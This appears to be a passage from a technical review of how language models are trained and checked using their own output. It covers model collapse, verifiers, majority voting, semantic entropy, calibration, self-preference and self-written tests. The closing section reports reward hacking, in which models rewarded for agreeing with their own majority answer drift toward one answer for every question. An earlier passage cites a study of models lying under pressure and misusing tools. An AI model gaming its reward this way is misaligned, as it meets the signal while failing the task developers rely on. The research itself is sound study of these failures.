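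Disagreement between teacher and student is not much more informative. Li and colleagues found that the initial gap between a teacher's and a student's probabilities did not predict whether training would help or harm, and that accuracy could fall even when training ran smoothly. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) had two small Qwen3 models continue an answer many times from the same point, counted how often each choice of token led to a correct answer, and compared this with the direction in which the teacher would push the student. The size of the disagreement at a token was only weakly related to whether the teacher's guidance was useful, with correlations below 0.05.

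The guidance was more useful on attempts that ended in a wrong answer than on those that ended in a right one. For the smaller model on a reading test, the guidance's average alignment with success was 0.044 on wrong attempts and 0.011 on right ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. To apply the teacher only where it helps most, a developer would need an answer key to find the wrong attempts.

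## Training each generation on the last one's output

A model can generate whole examples, not only answers to existing questions. A developer can train a second model on them, train a third on the second one's output, and so on. This can also happen by accident, because people publish AI-written text on the web and developers collect web text to train new models. The resulting loss of quality or diversity is called model collapse, although authors define the term differently.

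Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, brought the idea to wide attention. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation of each block of 64 tokens in the training set, and the next generation trained on these continuations. The researchers measured each generation's perplexity on real articles. The first fine-tuned model had a perplexity of 34, meaning it was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Without fine-tuning, the model's perplexity was 115.

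Later generations did worse than the first but still far better than the model without fine-tuning. The paper describes the loss in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. The first reading fits better with *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025). *Position* examined an earlier version of the experiment and reported that perplexity in later generations was 12.5% to 50% higher than in the first. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and for longer, the loss in performance was minor.

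More of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but later generations also produced some that the first model would almost never have generated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Part of the shift towards likely text may come from generating it with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out rare ones even when the model has learned them.

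### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a model learns how often each diagnosis occurs in 1,000 patient records, then randomly generates 1,000 new records using those frequencies as probabilities. A diagnosis that appears once in the original has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of being absent from the new records. If it is absent, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it never comes back. A diagnosis that appears in 300 of the original records is almost certain to appear in the new records.

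Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. If each model only copies the frequencies in the previous model's output, eventually only one diagnosis remains. Each diagnosis's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so one that made up 1% of the records has a 99% chance of disappearing.

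Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the expected number of rounds before only one outcome is left grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. They estimate that with web-scale data, people could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse. A large dataset doesn't protect rare cases in the same way. An outcome that appears once has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the next round, whether the dataset has a thousand records or a trillion. Real language models do more than copy frequencies, so these figures are only a rough guide to how they behave.

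### Fitting a normal distribution to its own samples

The same thing happens to a model that fits a smooth curve. Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The first model fits a mean and variance to 100 real heights by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the data most probable. It then generates 100 heights, the second model fits a mean and variance to those, and so on.

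The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so with n samples the estimate is too small on average by a factor of (n − 1)/n. After t rounds,

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × original variance.

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per round. After 100 rounds, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

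| Rounds | Variance, average over many runs | Variance, median run | Squared error of the mean, average over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 10% |
| 50 | 61% | 37% | 39% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 63% |

All figures are shares of the original variance. The mean drifts because each generation estimates it from only 100 heights, and nothing corrects the estimates. On average, the variance lost from the spread is added to the error in the mean.

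The median run keeps much less variance than the average because a few runs keep most of theirs and pull the average up. The standard correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the average variance at 100%, but the typical run still loses variance. For example, if a variance is equally likely to rise or fall by half, it stays the same on average, but one rise and one fall leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Shumailov and colleagues prove that with the corrected estimate the variance still goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse should therefore be defined by what happens in a single run, since someone training a large model gets only one.

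### Why each generation passes its own test

A model of height with a standard deviation of 4 cm generates samples with a standard deviation of about 4 cm, so, like Dawid's forecaster, it passes any test that uses its own distribution. Comparing it with the previous generation hardly helps, because the variance falls by about 1% per generation, while an estimate of the variance from 100 samples varies by about 14% by chance.

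Someone who had kept the original 100 heights could easily see that the spread had shrunk. The standard deviation of those heights is about 10 cm, while the hundredth model's is 3.7 cm in the median run. But the original heights probably include only two or three people more than 20 cm above average, and most likely nobody more than 30 cm above. Comparing the model's output with them could not show whether it had stopped generating heights that extreme, because a fixed set of real data can reveal the loss of only the cases it contains.

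Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, tracked how varied a language model's replies were over 50 generations. They gave every generation the same prompts, used the same program to convert each reply into 384 numbers, and measured how widely the replies were spread. When each generation started again from the original model and trained on newly generated text, the spread in a typical dimension fell to about 67% of its starting value. When each generation instead continued from the previous one's weights, it fell to about 2%. The decline began before the replies looked repetitive. Because the baseline was the starting model's replies, these figures measure lost variety, not accuracy. The result also depends on the measure used, since a more cautious one based on a worst-case bound barely changed in the second experiment.

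### Keeping the old data

In these examples, each generation's data replace the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that older data remain available after a model is trained. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories and had them write a new dataset of the same size. They then trained the next generation either on the new stories alone or on the original stories plus all those generated so far. The error on held-out stories rose when new stories replaced old ones, and stayed the same or fell when they accumulated.

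Accumulation also gave later models more data, which could have explained the difference. But when the researchers replaced the old stories with an equally large set of newly generated ones, the error still rose, though more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment measured drift from another model's writing.)

Linear regression shows why keeping the data helps. If E₁ is the first model's error, the expected error after n rounds is

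replaced: E₁ × n

accumulated: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

Each round adds noise to the labels. If new data replaces the old, the next model is fitted to all of that noise on top of the noise from earlier rounds. If data accumulates, the i-th batch is only 1/i of the total, so its noise has 1/i of the effect on the model and 1/i² of the effect on the squared error. These contributions never add up to more than π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error from one round. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times that of one round with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation. The expected variance of the heights also levels off under accumulation, at about 98% of the original, according to a formula in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026).

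This is good evidence that accumulation prevents runaway error, but the generated data do not improve the model. A multiplier of 1.64 is worse than the multiplier of 1 from fitting only the first batch. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) make this point about estimating an average in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, where the same π²/6 appears. Accumulation also worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, the error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

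### Eight definitions of collapse

Whether accumulation avoids collapse depends partly on the definition of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, vanishing variance, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of examples unlike any real data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also notes that the field has no general definition.

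Researchers can therefore disagree about the same graph. In one experiment with generated faces, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped increasing. The *Nature* experiment with Wikipedia articles is open to the same dispute. Its error levelled off and likely text became more common, so Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it counts as collapse only because later generations produced text that the first would not have written.

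They expect no catastrophic rise in error for large models trained on web data, because developers keep old data and try to improve its quality. They do expect rare cases to disappear, without knowing how many or how fast. Their reading of the evidence seems reasonable, although two of them also worked on the accumulation study, and the studies they draw on mostly used small models. A developer who tracks only average error could miss the loss of rare cases, the harm these researchers think most likely.

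### Real data that arrive too late

A model can avoid collapse without training on real data directly. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, study several models that learn from each other. In their definition, a model collapses when its error is much larger than if it had trained on the same amount of real data. Suppose laboratory A retrains its model only on the model's own output, and laboratory B trains its model on real data mixed with A's output. A's model collapses. B's model also collapses, because A's growing errors reach it despite the real data. Laboratory C's model does not collapse, although it trains only on the output of a fourth model, which learns from real data in every round.

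Even a steady supply of real data may fail to correct a model. Amin and colleagues study a classifier that trains on all the labels collected so far. In each round, the previous classifier supplies a share α of the new labels and the rest are true, but the data doesn't show which are which. The standard approach, empirical risk minimisation, picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data.

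Suppose one kind of email makes up one in 1,000 messages, and the first 1,000 labelled messages include none (a 37% chance). The classifier has to guess how to label this kind of email and guesses wrong. If α is 75%, about three quarters of the later labels for this kind of email repeat the mistake, and a quarter are right. The classifier follows the majority, so it keeps making the mistake and adding more wrong labels. A run of true labels early on could still put the true labels in the majority, but there is at least a 50% chance (2α − 1) that the wrong labels stay ahead forever. If α is below half, the true labels eventually outnumber the wrong ones.

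The data contain the information needed to correct the mistake, and Amin and colleagues prove that other algorithms can use it. One occasionally releases a classifier that answers at random. The labels from those rounds contain no systematic mistake, so the true ones form a majority. A better algorithm checks each label against the prediction of the classifier in use at the time. A label that contradicts the prediction must be true, because any label produced by the classifier would match it. This check requires a record of past classifiers and assumes that the real labels contain no errors.

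Training on a previous generation's output can cause useful variables to be discarded before the final model is trained. When there are many more variables than examples, statisticians often start by discarding those that seem unrelated to the outcome, a step called screening. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested repeated screening on a public dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression variables. In each generation, a model supplied the pseudo-labels for the next, and a screening method ranked the genes by how closely they tracked the current labels. The selected genes drifted away from those that the true labels would have selected. Zhang and Chen then restored the true labels and fitted a final model to the selected genes. Its error on held-out data still increased over the generations, because the model could not use genes that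 had already been discarded.

Accumulating data can prevent this if the pooled labels still rank the relevant genes above the others. If the ranking has reversed, adding more data with the same labels only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

### Filtering by a verifier

Developers can also check generated data before training on them. A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects examples, such as a person, another model or a program that runs generated code. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) show how much a good verifier could add. They trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices and had it keep 50 candidate answers to each problem. For 60.4% of the problems, at least one candidate was within 1% of the correct answer. But the candidate the model rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%, slightly below the 20.2% it achieved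 when it generated only one answer. The model often produced a good answer but did not give it the highest probability.

The verifier does not have to be perfect. Suppose a share p of the generated labels is wrong, and the verifier keeps a share φ of the right labels and ψ of the wrong ones. In a two-class problem with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that the next model learns the correct rule if

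p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

Training succeeds when more right labels than wrong ones get through the verifier. This condition is pψ < (1 − p)φ, where p is the fraction of labels that are wrong, ψ is the fraction of wrong labels the verifier keeps, and φ is the fraction of right labels it keeps. For example, if 800 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the verifier keeps 15% of those and 90% of the right ones, 120 wrong labels and 180 right ones remain. Training succeeds even though 40% of the remaining labels are wrong. With this verifier, the limit is p = 86%, compared with 50% without a verifier. Above the limit, the model learns the exact opposite of the correct rule.

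The theorem assumes that the verifier judges each example independently and treats the two classes alike. Because the ratio ψ/φ is an average, a verifier could do well overall but accept every wrong label on scans from one unusual scanner, because it has the same flaw as the model that labelled them. Measuring φ and ψ requires some true labels. A more capable verifier is not always better. Llama 2's news summaries gave worse results when the stronger Llama 3 selected them than when Llama 2 did.

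Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study a regression model whose verifier knows the truth but only accepts or rejects. Suppose the right answer is 10, the model's prediction is 12, and the verifier accepts anything from 9 to 11. The model adds random noise to its prediction to generate many answers, then learns from the accepted ones:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Share accepted | Average accepted answer |
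|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 10.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 10.07 |
| 20 | 4% | 10.00 |

With little noise, the verifier accepts only answers near 11, and the model keeps much of its error. With more noise, the accepted answers spread over the whole window and average close to 10. With too much noise, the verifier rejects most of the samples. Sheen and Zhou prove that if the window is narrow enough compared with the noise, and the verifier accepts enough samples, repeated rounds shrink the model's initial error by a constant factor each time. The improvement comes from the verifier, because each acceptance gives information about the true answer.

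When training updates only some of the model's parameters, as some fine-tuning methods do to save compute, making the verifier stricter first lowers the error and then raises it. Errors in the frozen parameters act as extra noise, and a narrower acceptance window leaves fewer samples to average out that noise.

### Selecting by a narrow standard

Sheen and Zhou's verifier compares each answer with the truth, but a hospital may only be able to check whether generated patient records resemble those of its own patients. Qiao and colleagues show that selecting data by resemblance can speed up collapse. They analyse a model that generates data from a normal distribution and keeps the share of samples closest to a preferred point, such as the hospital's average patient. The model's mean moves to that point and its variance goes to zero, even when all the old data, including the original real data,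 stay in the training set.

Suppose the verifier keeps the half of the generated heights nearest the average. The heights it keeps have only about 14% of the variance before selection. If each generation trains only on the selected heights, two rounds reduce the variance to about 2% of its original value. If the data accumulate, the same drop takes about 100 rounds, but without selection the variance would have stayed near 98% over those rounds. Each record that passes looks realistic, and the average record looks more realistic than before, so the hospital could easily mistake the result for an improvement.

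Qiao and colleagues propose that several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging their raw records. In their experiments, the shared reference reduced the loss of diversity. It would not help with types of patients that none of the institutions has treated.

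## Asking a language model to check its own answers

Someone who asks a language model a new question usually has no independent way to verify the answer, so the model often has to check its own work. A developer can sample more answers and see whether they agree, or ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. If the answer is a program, the model can also write tests for it.

### Sampling the same question again

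Majority vote, also called self-consistency, suits questions with a short final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) describes the procedure:

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step before answering.
2. Sample many responses, with enough randomness for the reasoning to vary.
3. Ignore the reasoning and count the final answers.
4. Return the most common answer.

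Voting over sampled answers relies on the wrong answers differing from one another. There are many ways to make a mistake, so two faulty chains of reasoning are less likely to reach the same answer than two sound ones. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school maths problems.

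The textbook also states that accuracy keeps improving with more samples, but this is not true of every question. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time. If no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be right. If one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, a large vote will almost always be wrong, and the user would do better with a single sample. (A later section covers developers who train models on the majority answer.)

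Counting does not work for answers in free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning first:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model judges this.
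3. Work out the probability p of each group, either from the probabilities the model gave its answers or simply as the group's share of the samples.
4. Calculate the entropy, H = Σ p × log₂(1/p), over the groups.

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gives an example in which a small Qwen model answered a multiple-choice question five times with D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4 for D and 0.2 for each of the others, so

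H = 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) + 3 × 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.53 + 1.39 = 1.92 bits.

The entropy of five samples is highest when all of them differ, at 2.32 bits. If all five agree, they form one group with p = 1, and the entropy is 1 × log₂ 1 = 0.

A majority vote would have chosen D, but the right answer was B. The entropy was above a threshold of 1.34 bits, so Mudgal's system instead passed the question to a larger model, which answered B. Mudgal had set that threshold using a few questions with known answers.

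Farquhar and colleagues used AUC to measure how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. But its grouping of answers by meaning can be too strict. When a model sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated it as uncertain although both answers were right.

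A model that writes a person's biography twice may cover their family once and their career the next time without contradicting itself, so longer texts need to be split into claims that can be checked one at a time. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Variation among those answers picked out false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

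### When every sample is wrong

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that when all of a model's sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, the shared answer was wrong nearly half the time in some datasets. The paper's results for Qwen3-8B imply an error rate for these unanimous answers of about 44% on a set of Chinese questions and 25% on English trivia. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones among them is exactly 0.5.

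Ma and colleagues try to tell these answers apart using logits, the raw scores a model computes for each possible token before converting the scores to probabilities. The conversion keeps the differences between scores but discards their overall level. For example, scores of 10 and 5 give two tokens the same probabilities as scores of 2 and −3, but the higher scores may mean that the model had more relevant training data. On the unanimous answers, this measure had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.67. That is better than chance, which would give 0.5, but someone relying on it would still miss many of the errors.

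Mudgal found a more extreme case in Gemma3-1B, a small Google model. Its semantic entropy was close to zero on all five benchmarks, although it got only 53% of the answers right on average, so the system had little reason to pass its questions to a larger model. (These tests were small, with 20 to 50 questions each.)

Questions about common misconceptions are especially difficult for this kind of check. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 such questions with right and wrong answers supplied. For Qwen2-7B, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.58, while a classifier that read the model's internal activations, trained on answers with true labels, reached 0.94. The comparison may be unfair to semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's own answers to a question vary and isn't designed to choose between two supplied answers. Classifiers trained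 on TruthfulQA alone also transferred poorly to other question sets, with an average AUC between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model.

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer even when it can give the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time they asked directly, then reworded the prompts around those questions. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they report high-certainty wrong answers at rates of 9% to 43%. Resampling the reworded prompt would rarely reveal these errors. Comparing its answer with the answer to the direct prompt would reveal a contradiction, but a user without an answer key would not know which to believe.

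### Asking for a probability

A model can also rate its own answer. The best-known method, P(True), dates from 2022. The prompt contains several answers sampled from the model, followed by a question about whether a particular one is (a) true or (b) false. The confidence score is the probability the model gives to "a" as the next token. A simpler alternative is to ask the model to write its confidence as a percentage.

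In early tests, larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format, and P(True) worked better when the model saw several of its own sampled answers before judging one. But in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) had an average AUC of only 0.698, even though the prompt included up to 20 examples with correct verdicts. P(True) improved with model size, and the models tested are all old now.

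How well P(True) works also depends heavily on the questions. For Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues report an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets, but 0.64 in one analysis of TruthfulQA and 0.48 in another. A model that has learned a misconception as fact will tend to give the wrong answer and then, because of the same misconception, call it true.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, measured calibration on a broad exam-style benchmark. The table gives the average gap between confidence and the actual success rate, in percentage points, for the answers of two models:

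| Source of the confidence score | Answers of Llama 3.1 8B | Answers of Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 22 | 20 |
| Written percentage | 16 | 16 |
| A model trained on the answerer's graded answers | 2 | 4 |

The training used about 10,000 answers that a judge with access to the answer key had marked right or wrong. The large improvement in calibration therefore came from an outside check.

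Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a model is the best judge of its own answers. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Llama scores 78.3% on the benchmark, so always predicting a correct answer would do about as well. When both models were also given Llama's answer, Qwen judged it more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

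Closer study does show a small advantage for self-assessment on some questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own internal activations or another model's. Across all questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. One reason is that the models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions, so activations that predicted one model's result also predicted the other's. On the remaining questions, where only one model was right, a model's own activations were about 5% better for factual questions but no better for maths. This makes sense if factual answers depend on what a particular model has memorised, while any capable model can detect that a maths problem is hard. But finding the questions where the advantage appears requires an answer key.

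### Predicting behaviour and knowing the truth

Models may be better at predicting their own behavior than at judging whether their answers are correct. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) asked models about their responses to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character would be or whether they would choose the option that makes more money, then checked the predictions by running the models on the actual prompts. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common response.

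Binder and colleagues trained each model on thousands of examples of its own behaviour, and trained a different model on the same examples. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%, so GPT-4o's greater ability can't explain the result. They suggest that a model may internally simulate its response and then report a property of it. Their models could not report properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

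Later evidence conflicts. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions with their actual behaviour in nine evaluations, on matters such as lying under pressure and misusing tools. The correlation was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. It was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves, so the models seemed to be describing AI assistants in general. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its behaviour more than another model's explanation of the same answer did. Differences in the task may partly explain the disagreement. Binder and colleagues trained their models on short, simple predictions, and *Strangers to Themselves* found that similar training taught narrow self-predictions that did not transfer broadly. The training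 also changed the behaviour that the model was supposed to predict.

Even if a model could predict its own answers perfectly, that would not make it good at judging whether they are correct. Suppose a model always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. It could correctly predict, with complete confidence, that it will answer "Sydney". Running the model is enough to test that prediction, but finding out that the capital is Canberra requires information about Australia.

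### Preferring its own text

When a language model compares texts, it often rates its own above another model's, even where people see no difference in quality. This tendency, called self-preference, would be expected in any judge that favours text it finds probable. Suppose the judge has distribution p, another model has distribution q, and the judge scores each text by the logarithm of its probability under p. If the two models' texts are equally varied (have the same entropy), then

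average score of own text − average score of the other's text = D(q‖p),

where D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from p. It is never negative. The judge therefore gives its own text the higher average score whenever the models differ, regardless of which one writes better. Real judges don't score text by probability alone, but familiar phrasing could influence them in a similar way.

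The same score is less of a problem when the judge generated all the candidates, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues described earlier, because no candidate has this advantage over the others.

A developer can't measure self-preference from the judge's verdicts alone. If a judge prefers its own text in 70 of 100 pairs, its text may simply be better. If people who don't know the authors prefer it in only 50 of those pairs, the other 20 points are bias. Using a different model as judge removes the preference for its own text, but the two models may still share errors. (A later section covers how to correct for a judge's mistakes.)

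### Tests a model writes for its own programs

Programs seem better suited to self-checking because a computer can run them. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models write a program for each problem and then ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should produce. They ran the program on the inputs, and if an output did not match, the model revised the program, for up to two rounds. They graded the final program with the benchmark's own tests.

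The table gives the percentage of problems that two of the models solved. HumanEval+ has basic problems, and LiveCodeBench has harder ones from programming competitions.

| What the model saw before revising | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 87.8 | 89.0 | 46.0 | 55.8 |
| Only whether its own tests failed | 86.6 | 86.6 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
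| Details of its own failed tests | 85.4 | 79.3 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| Details of failed benchmark tests | 92.1 | 94.5 | not reported | not reported |

Self-written tests made both GPT-4o and Claude worse on the basic problems but helped GPT-4o on the harder ones. Claude was able to use feedback well, since details from the benchmark's tests raised its score to 94.5%, but details from its own tests lowered it to 79.3%.

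Running a program is an outside check on what it does, but the expected output it is compared with comes from the model and may be wrong. On HumanEval, 97.6% of the inputs that GPT-4o wrote were valid and 89.8% of its expected outputs were right. Every expected output was right for 59% of problems. If the errors had been independent, that share would have been about 0.898¹⁰, or 34%, so the errors were concentrated in certain problems. This would happen if the model had misinterpreted those problems. The program and its tests may then contain the same misinterpretation, in which case the program will pass despite being wrong.

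Wrong tests do most damage when most programs are already right. Suppose 40% of test sets contain a wrong expected output, and that every wrong program fails at least one test. With GPT-4o's success rates, 100 problems on each benchmark would give roughly these results:

| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs that fail a wrong test | 35 of 88 | 18 of 46 |
| Wrong programs that fail | 12 of 12 | 54 of 54 |
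| Share of failures that are false alarms | 75% | 25% |

On the basic problems, a failed test would usually mean that the test was wrong, and the model would often change a program that already worked. Chen and colleagues did find more false alarms than real bugs on the basic benchmarks. On the harder problems, a failed test is more likely to indicate a real bug, even if the tests are no better.

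They also showed the model what happened as the program ran, including the values of the program's variables at each stage, but gave it no expected outputs. After two rounds, this raised all four models' scores on LiveCodeBench by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Results on basic problems were mixed but mostly positive. The gains were small, perhaps because the model still had to decide whether the behaviour was correct.

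Another difficulty is that the most useful tests are the hardest to write. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin et al., 2025) gives the example of a function that should return the next palindrome after a number, but fails unless the number is a multiple of 10. The input 120 correctly returns 121, so it doesn't reveal the bug. The input 123 does, but only if the model knows that the answer should be 131. Inputs that exposed bugs tended to be unusual cases, and the models were worse at predicting the correct output for them.

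Prasad and colleagues reduce the damage from wrong tests in two ways. They have the model predict each test's expected output eight times and keep the test only if more than half of the predictions agree. They also generate several tests, show the model one that its program fails, and undo its revision unless the new program passes more of the tests than the old one. With a test writer trained on reference solutions, these steps helped a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solve 12.9 percentage points more of a set of difficult debugging problems than it did without tests. However, every program in that set had a bug, so a wrong test could not lead the model to break a working program. Majority agreement would also keep a test if the model predicted the same wrong output every time.

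### Practising on artificial errors

If models are poor at finding their own mistakes, a developer might try to teach them by training them on correct solutions with errors inserted. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three small models, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. One in five training solutions contained one to four inserted errors. Each error was followed by a statement that there had been a mistake, and then by the correct step. The models were trained to produce the statement and the correction, but not the error.

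The researchers then stopped solutions just after an error and had the model continue. Some errors were artificial, and others were real ones made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of the real ones. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the real errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the original error. Overall accuracy rose by about 10 points for two models on Sudoku and hardly changed otherwise.

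Wu and colleagues tested whether the artificial errors looked different from the real ones in multiplication. Given 10,000 attempts at the same step, their error generator exactly reproduced more than 95% of each model's real mistakes. The two kinds of error seem to differ in where they occur. The generator put errors at random places, including steps that the model would normally get right, whereas a real error occurs at a step where the model assigns a high probability to the wrong result. The model is likely to do the same when it checks that step. Its score on artificial errors can therefore greatly overstate how many of its own it would catch. A developer who wants the true figure has to collect the model's real errors, which requires knowing the right answers.

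## Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer

Because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single answer, a developer can also use it as a training label. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for each of its answers and becomes more likely to give answers like the rewarded ones. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same questions it will be tested on, without seeing the answer key. Each update has four steps:

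1. Sample 64 answers to each question.
2. Take the most common final answer as the label.
3. Give an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Change the model to make the rewarded answers more likely, then repeat with the changed model.

Zuo and colleagues applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in maths, on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark. Single-answer accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. Majority accuracy, the share of problems on which the most common of 64 answers is right, rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, according to figures cited in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026). Single-answer accuracy also rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems, but fell slightly on graduate-level science questions, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

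Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, a smaller version of the model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, a lower share than at any of the next three difficulty levels. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Training cut this average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on these problems to 71.2%. The model may have been failing easy problems because its answers rambled on until they reached the limit, and a reward for agreement can correct that without teaching it any maths.

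The method also worked on AIME 2024, although the majority label was right for only 37% of the problems at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards still matched those an answer key would have given. Suppose the right answer to a question is 7, and a model gives ten answers, with 3 appearing twice and eight other numbers, including 7, appearing once each. The majority label is 3, so the two 3s wrongly receive a reward and the 7 wrongly receives none. The other seven answers are wrong and correctly receive none, so 70% of the rewards are right.

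This figure overstates the quality of the label. The update compares each reward with the average for the question, which is 0.2 here, so it makes the wrong answer 3 more likely and every other answer less likely, including 7. A high share of correct rewards therefore doesn't explain why the method works.

### One answer to every question

A model that answers "7" to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that long training can lead to almost exactly this behaviour. They rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreement on three sets of maths problems and tested it on others. With two of the sets, its accuracy peaked about as high as with true labels. With the third, a harder set called DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true labels, peaked after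 400 to 600 updates, and then collapsed.

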